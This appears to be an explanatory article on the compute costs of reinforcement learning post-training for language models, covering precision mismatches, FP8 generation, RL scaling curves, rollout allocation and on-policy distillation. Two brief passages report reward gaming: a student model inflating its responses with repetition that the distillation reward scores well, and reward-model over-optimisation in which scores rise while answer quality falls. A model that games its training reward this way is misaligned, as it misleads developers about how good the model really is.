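| Remedy | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Wider clipping, CISPO | none |
| GSPO | none, and it may save a forward pass |
| Truncated or masked weights | one more forward pass on each response |
| Replaying experts | 1.9% to 32% more time per step, plus memory |
| FP16 in both engines | no loss of speed |
| 32-bit numbers for generation | generation takes nearly three times as long |
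| Exactly matching engines | slower generation |

A forward pass runs the model on a response, and a backward pass computes how to change the parameters. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, an extra forward pass raises the computation per update from the equivalent of three forward passes to four. Qi and colleagues put the overhead at about 25%, which is the extra pass's share of the new total, though the increase over the original amount is a third.

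In Yu and colleagues' timings, training steps with truncated weights took about 28% longer per token than steps without correction. The total time per step was nearly the same, 30.5 seconds with truncated weights and 30.7 without correction, but the corrected model's responses were 22% shorter. This comparison covers only training, because generation ran at the same time on other GPUs.

How much replay slows training depends on the software. Replay added 32% to the time per step in veRL but only 1.9% in *Relax*, which moves the recorded choices while other work is going on.

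Higher precision requires less extra computation if a team uses it only where it matters. The MiniMax team traced most of its mismatch to the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into token probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers there raised the correlation between the engines' probabilities from around 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward, which had been stuck, began to rise. Qi and colleagues cite other work in which this fix didn't prevent a collapse.

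### Savings and risks of 8-bit generation

Laboratories also have a reason to lower precision, because it speeds up generation. Numbers in FP8, an 8-bit format, take up half the memory of 16-bit ones, so a GPU can fetch them faster and work on more responses at once. Qiu and colleagues, at Nvidia, measured the speedup. For a dense 8-billion-parameter model, 8-bit parameters and calculations made generation 10% to 20% faster, and storing the KV cache in 8 bits as well raised the gain to 44%. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, 8-bit parameters and calculations alone made generation 30% to 50% faster. If generation takes up 70% of the time in each iteration, a 44% gain makes the whole iteration about 27% faster.

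Generating in 8-bit precision while training in 16-bit widens the mismatch between the generation and training engines. When Qiu and colleagues used truncated importance weights, the dense model learned as well as it did with BF16. Without them, it learned noticeably worse. The mixture-of-experts model also did as well as with BF16 in one experiment, but in another it crashed around step 700 even with the weights. Keeping the router in BF16 reduces the mismatch. Qiu and colleagues suggest masking or replay as stronger protection, but they didn't test either.

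Using FP8 for training as well reduced the mismatch between the engines, and the mixture of experts then matched BF16's accuracy. The training side ran no faster, so the benefit was stability. The choice of 8-bit format also mattered. The gradient spike described earlier happened when Qiu and colleagues used a format with a maximum of 448 for everything, which many gradients in the expert layers exceeded. A run that used a format with a maximum of 57,344 for the gradients stayed stable.

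Suppose a run takes 1,000 hours in BF16 and 800 with 8-bit generation. If the 8-bit run crashes 70% of the way through and the team has to start again in BF16, the total is 560 + 1,000 = 1,560 hours. Eight-bit generation therefore saves time on average only if the chance of such a crash is below about 26%. A usable checkpoint from before the run became unstable would make a higher risk acceptable. One crash in a handful of published runs is too little evidence to estimate the real probability, but it is a good reason to use FP8 for both generation and training, or for neither, when the model is a mixture of experts.

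## What additional compute buys, and when distillation costs less

DeepSeek used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI increased its own by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

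Public figures for 2026 are less exact. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on the site of the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. That ratio would be very different from R1-Zero's, but the report is second-hand and gives no GPU-hours.

Measuring in GPU-hours also overstates the computation in reinforcement learning, because generating text leaves much of a GPU's speed unused. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of a GPU's peak speed and pretraining at 15% to 35%. At the midpoints, a GPU performs half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining, so R1-Zero's 3.75% of GPU-hours would be about 1.9% of the operations.

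### Predicting a long run from a short one

A laboratory that is about to spend 100,000 GPU-hours would like to know in advance what it will get. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this problem in 2025, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems, had the policy attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and recorded the pass rate. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

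R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose, hypothetically, that R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 4,000. The pass rate is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40, after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 16,000 and 0.58 after 100,000. The first 4,000 GPU-hours raise it by 0.20, while the last 84,000 raise it by only about 0.06.

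The table compares this run with two other invented recipes that have the same R0 and B.

| Recipe | A | Cmid | 4,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Faster, same ceiling | 0.6 | 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Faster, lower ceiling | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A team that compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the third over the first, but by 16,000 the first would be ahead. Khatri and colleagues saw such crossings in real runs. Small batches, for instance, often did better early but levelled off at lower performance.

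*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* combines the best training choices it tested into a recipe called ScaleRL. For the largest run, it fits a curve of pass rate against compute to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extends it to 100,000. The actual pass rate followed the curve closely. The paper does the same for a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict its results at 45,000.

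The second half of a very long run is relatively easy to predict because the curve is nearly flat by then. In the invented case, the pass rate rises by only 0.014 between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, less than the ±0.02 margin that Khatri and colleagues found for the ceiling when they repeated a run three times. The mixture-of-experts prediction is probably a harder test, and so are the many smaller runs in which they used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the result at 16,000.

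### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic recipe at a time. Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO or GSPO, both described in the previous section, raised the ceiling substantially. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer responses also raised the ceiling, but they slowed early training.

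Other choices mainly changed how fast the policy approached its ceiling. These included how the loss was averaged over tokens, how advantages were scaled, and whether the policy was updated while responses were still being generated.

The results were different when the team started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and removed one part at a time. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling. Going back to the DAPO loss barely changed the ceiling but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, and removing the 32-bit fix made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the parts evidently protect against the same problem, since the mismatch between the generation and training engines seems to affect CISPO less than DAPO. The fix did help the mixture-of-experts model, even with the rest of the recipe in place, so seeing little benefit in a small run doesn't justify leaving it out of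 a large one.

### How far the curve can be trusted

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* objects that a short run may not contain enough information to locate the ceiling. For example, a second invented recipe could have a ceiling of 1.0 and a Cmid of 8,000. The formula gives the original recipe and this one pass rates of 0.236 and 0.238 after 400 GPU-hours, too close for an experiment to tell apart, but 0.58 and 0.94 after 100,000. The fit becomes useful only once the curve has started to bend, so a team has to complete a fairly long run before it can predict a longer one.

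The curve also applies to only one base model and one set of problems. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), a newsletter article on the study, points out that laboratories use pretraining scaling laws to choose a model's size and data, whereas this curve mostly helps them decide which algorithm to run for longer. It adds that the study doesn't show how different data would change the results, and that harder problems for stronger models may be scarce.

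More importantly, every reward in the study came from an automatic check on maths or code. With a learned reward, over-optimisation can make the answers worse while the reward model's scores keep rising. The study's formula can only rise or level off, so a laboratory that fits it would be predicting those scores rather than the quality of the answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether much larger runs are worth paying for. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If this pattern holds for smaller steps, matching a tenfold increase per answer would take a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, that would mean 10 million GPU-hours, nearly four times its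 pretraining. Ord concludes that the early gains were affordable only because laboratories started from such small runs, and that most future gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of this argument but objects that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The differences between recipes in Khatri and colleagues' study support the objection about efficiency. If a better loss and more precise arithmetic can raise the ceiling, a curve fitted to OpenAI's early models is weak evidence of what the next run will achieve.

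DeepSeek has also found a way to continue training after a single run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes merging the parameters of checkpoints from several runs and starting the next run from the merged model. Scores on coding tasks kept rising across successive runs. A curve fitted to the first run wouldn't have predicted this rise, because each merge changes the starting point.

### The starting model matters

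Reinforcement learning is more effective on a better pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this with small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. The pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was a good predictor of the model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

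When the compute budget was small, it was best to use almost all of it for pretraining. For a 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The best split also depends on the developer's goal. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the chance of solving a puzzle on a single attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining was often the better way to improve the 16-attempt success rate.

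The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may not keep growing with the total budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that it first rises and then falls, and that pretraining gets the largest share throughout. The chess budgets may have been too small to reach the point where reinforcement learning's share declines.

Larger models also tend to learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the compute. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. The larger models used both compute and data more efficiently, though the advantage levelled off as size increased. They also found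 that when problems were scarce, the total amount of training data mattered more than the number of distinct problems, so a small collection can be worth reusing.

### More attempts or more updates

Once a laboratory has chosen a model and a budget, it has to decide how to use the rollouts it can afford. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours on this question. They divide the budget into three factors:

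total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million rollouts allows 4,096 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 updates with 512.

Few rollouts per problem worked best on small compute budgets, because frequent updates improved the policy quickly. These runs then levelled off and runs with more rollouts per problem overtook them, so the best number of rollouts rose with the budget, up to a limit. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems it could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, the limit was about 512, and even 2,048 brought no improvement over that. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the limit fell to 256. Two other models levelled off or got worse at 128 on easy problems, so the limit has to be found separately for each model and dataset.

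More rollouts per problem help partly by reducing interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem makes the policy worse at another. In runs with 8 rollouts per problem, pass rates on some problems that the model could originally solve fell to near zero by the end. With 128 rollouts per problem and the same total compute, progress was more even across problems.

On hard problems, which the model solved at most 6% of the time, the best number of rollouts per problem also rose with the budget but leveled off at a lower value. More rollouts helped the model find rare solutions, but many went to problems it never solved and couldn't learn from. Using fewer rollouts per problem left more compute for updates on problems it had begun to solve.

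The number of problems in each batch mattered less. On easy problems, varying it changed the final reward by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of rollouts per problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest using the smallest batch of problems that keeps training stable, choosing the number of rollouts to suit the compute budget, and using the remaining compute for updates. They also scale the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, with the square root of the number of rollouts per update, so four times as many rollouts would double the rate.

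Two earlier results seem to conflict with this advice but may be compatible with it. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from more than eight responses per prompt, and Khatri and colleagues found that anything from 8 to 32 gave nearly the same curve if the total batch size was fixed. Cheng and colleagues, however, saw an advantage from very large groups only with large budgets and far more than 32 rollouts.

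### When the reward also uses compute

Cheng and colleagues counted only rollouts, which is reasonable if an automatic check provides the reward. A learned reward takes compute away from both rollouts and updates. Wilhelm and Kao measured how this changes the best division of a fixed budget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with several kinds of reward and calculated

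update share = compute for updates / compute for rollouts, updates and rewards

With rule-based rewards, the runs that reached the highest reward used about 72% of their compute for updates. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, the best share of compute for updates was about 44%.

Most of this drop may come from including the reward model's compute in the total. Suppose a run uses 72 units of compute for updates and 28 for rollouts. Reading each token once with a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes 7/3 as much computation as generating it with a 3-billion-parameter policy, which adds about 65 units. Updates then make up 72 of 165 units, or 44%, although the balance between updates and rollouts hasn't changed. This can't be the full explanation when the reward takes little compute, yet a low-compute substitute for the process reward model gave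 almost the same best share, about 45%.

The best share also depended on how Wilhelm and Kao judged the result. When they measured final answers on two maths benchmarks, runs with many updates usually did best, even with the process reward model. That model led to the highest accuracy, 71.4%, compared with 70.8% for a simple check of the final answer. With 250 questions from each benchmark, a gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to use the larger reward model. They used only two rollouts per problem and trained a small set of added parameters, so the percentages may not hold for other set-ups.

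### Distillation with a grade for every token

A 10,000-token solution that is checked only at the end may receive just a single 0 or 1 as feedback. On-policy distillation provides far more information per response because a teacher model grades every token written by the student, the model in training. It requires a teacher that can already do the task.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes the procedure:

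1. The student writes a response, as in reinforcement learning.
2. The teacher reads it once and calculates the probability that it would have given each token.
3. Each token gets a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. The training code updates the student with these rewards in place of the usual advantages.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −3.9 when the teacher gives it 0.01 and +0.18 when the teacher gives it 0.6. Raising the average reward over the tokens the student samples reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher.

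In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the words that began the mistaken reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong answer itself, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

Ordinary distillation, which fine-tunes the student on responses that the teacher wrote, also provides information about every token. But the student then gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes, which the teacher may never make.

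However, *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds that the teacher's grades contain substantial noise because the teacher is grading text it wouldn't have written. It attributes much of the improvement to making unlikely tokens even less likely, and less of it to the teacher's guidance.

### How much it saves

The best-known result comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures, which give accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems for a student model that had already learned from teacher-written responses.

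| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the GPU-hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines used distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70% on the same test in about 150 steps. It estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than fine-tuning on more teacher-written responses, depending on whether the computation used to write those responses is included. The fine-tuning baseline was extrapolated to two million prompts rather than measured.

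Distillation can also work with very few prompts. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 responses in total, all to a single maths problem, and the student nearly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. The method doesn't need a known answer either, which saves the cost of building checks.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared distillation with GRPO by counting every operation. For a student with N parameters, GRPO takes about 10N operations per token: 2N to generate it, 2N to recalculate its probability and 6N for the update. Distillation adds 2 operations per token for each of the teacher's parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher therefore adds 40% to the computation per token, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher adds 160%.

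The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths competition problems. Compute is in units of 10^18 operations, and the last column adds the compute used to train the teacher in cases where they trained it.

| Training | Accuracy | Compute | With the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.9% | 10.1 | – |
| Distillation from an 8B Qwen3 model | 34.2% at its peak | 27.2 | not counted |
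| Distillation from the student's own GRPO checkpoint | 33.9% | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| The same, with one response per prompt instead of eight | 33.9% | 0.2 | 10.3 |

The claimed fiftyfold saving comes from the last row. The saving is real for the distillation stage, but anyone who wants only a maths model already has one when the GRPO run ends, and distilling it adds 2% to the cost for the same accuracy.

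Ready-made teachers generally did worse than GRPO for the same computation. GRPO did better even on problems that the teacher usually solved and the student never did. Liu and colleagues had expected ready-made teachers to do best there, because GRPO has almost no successes to learn from. On code, GRPO reached 46.4% with 0.6 units of compute, while distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7% after 68.7 units. With one response per prompt, a ready-made teacher beat GRPO on maths alone, but not on code or mixed tasks.

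Students of ready-made teachers also wrote longer and longer responses, often until they reached the limit, which increases the compute needed for every later step. These runs suggest that Thinking Machines is too optimistic in calling the distillation reward "unhackable" on the grounds that a student can do well on it only by writing what the teacher rates as likely. One possible reason is that the teacher rates each token given the text before it, so once a response starts repeating itself, it may rate further repetition as quite likely too.

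The tenfold saving for Qwen3 is hard to reconcile with these results. Part of the difference comes from counting GPU-hours instead of operations, since a GPU can process a finished response much more efficiently than generate one. Thinking Machines estimates that its ninefold saving in operations would be about eighteenfold in GPU-hours. The Qwen3 student had also been fine-tuned on teacher-written responses, which should have made its writing more like the teacher's. Liu and colleagues found that students got closer to their teachers when the two models' most likely tokens overlapped more from the start. But GRPO still outperformed distillation when they paired fine-tuned students with ready-made teachers, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

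A well-matched teacher can shorten the student's responses. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) combines a teacher's grades with reinforcement learning. With a GRPO-trained 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student soon learned to reason more concisely. Each training step then took less time than with GRPO, even though the teacher added computation.

### Combining specialists in one model

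Distillation makes more sense when no single model has all the skills a laboratory wants. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on maths and another on code, which took 10.7 units. They then trained a fresh copy on both kinds of problem, with the matching specialist as teacher for each. This took another 0.55 units, and the student matched both specialists. With four fields, training the specialists took 14.4 units and the final stage took 1.15.

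The alternative is to run GRPO on all the fields together. Even counting the specialists' training, distillation reached the joint run's accuracy with 42% less compute for two fields and 32% less for four. Using specialists may take less compute because each can have its own batch size, response limit and other settings, whereas joint training needs one compromise for all the fields. Different teams can also train the specialists at the same time. When one ready-made 8-billion-parameter teacher replaced the specialists, the four-field student's scores fell to zero in every field.

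DeepSeek does this on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the last stage of post-training used more than 40 teachers, covering every field in the training data. The best teacher for a field could come from a different stage of development or have a different architecture from the student. Some teachers may therefore have been by-products of earlier work, but DeepSeek still had to pay to train them, and the low cost of the final stage doesn't include that expense.

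Thinking Machines explains why distillation saves compute by comparing reinforcement learning to a search. Most of the compute goes to trying approaches that don't work, and once a model has found a good one, another can learn it without repeating the search. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, similarly recommend using scarce problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning on models strong enough to discover better behaviour, then passing what they learn to other models through a teacher's token-by-token grades.

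Whether distillation saves money overall depends on how many students share a teacher. At Qwen3's figures, each student trained by distillation instead of reinforcement learning saves 16,120 GPU-hours, so it would take seven students to make up for a teacher that took 100,000 GPU-hours to train. A laboratory that needs the large model anyway, and sells smaller versions of it, saves compute from the first student. The same is true when the teacher is an earlier version of the student. For example, Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on company documents, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model brought the score back to 83%, with no new reinforcement learning and no loss of what the model had learned from the documents.
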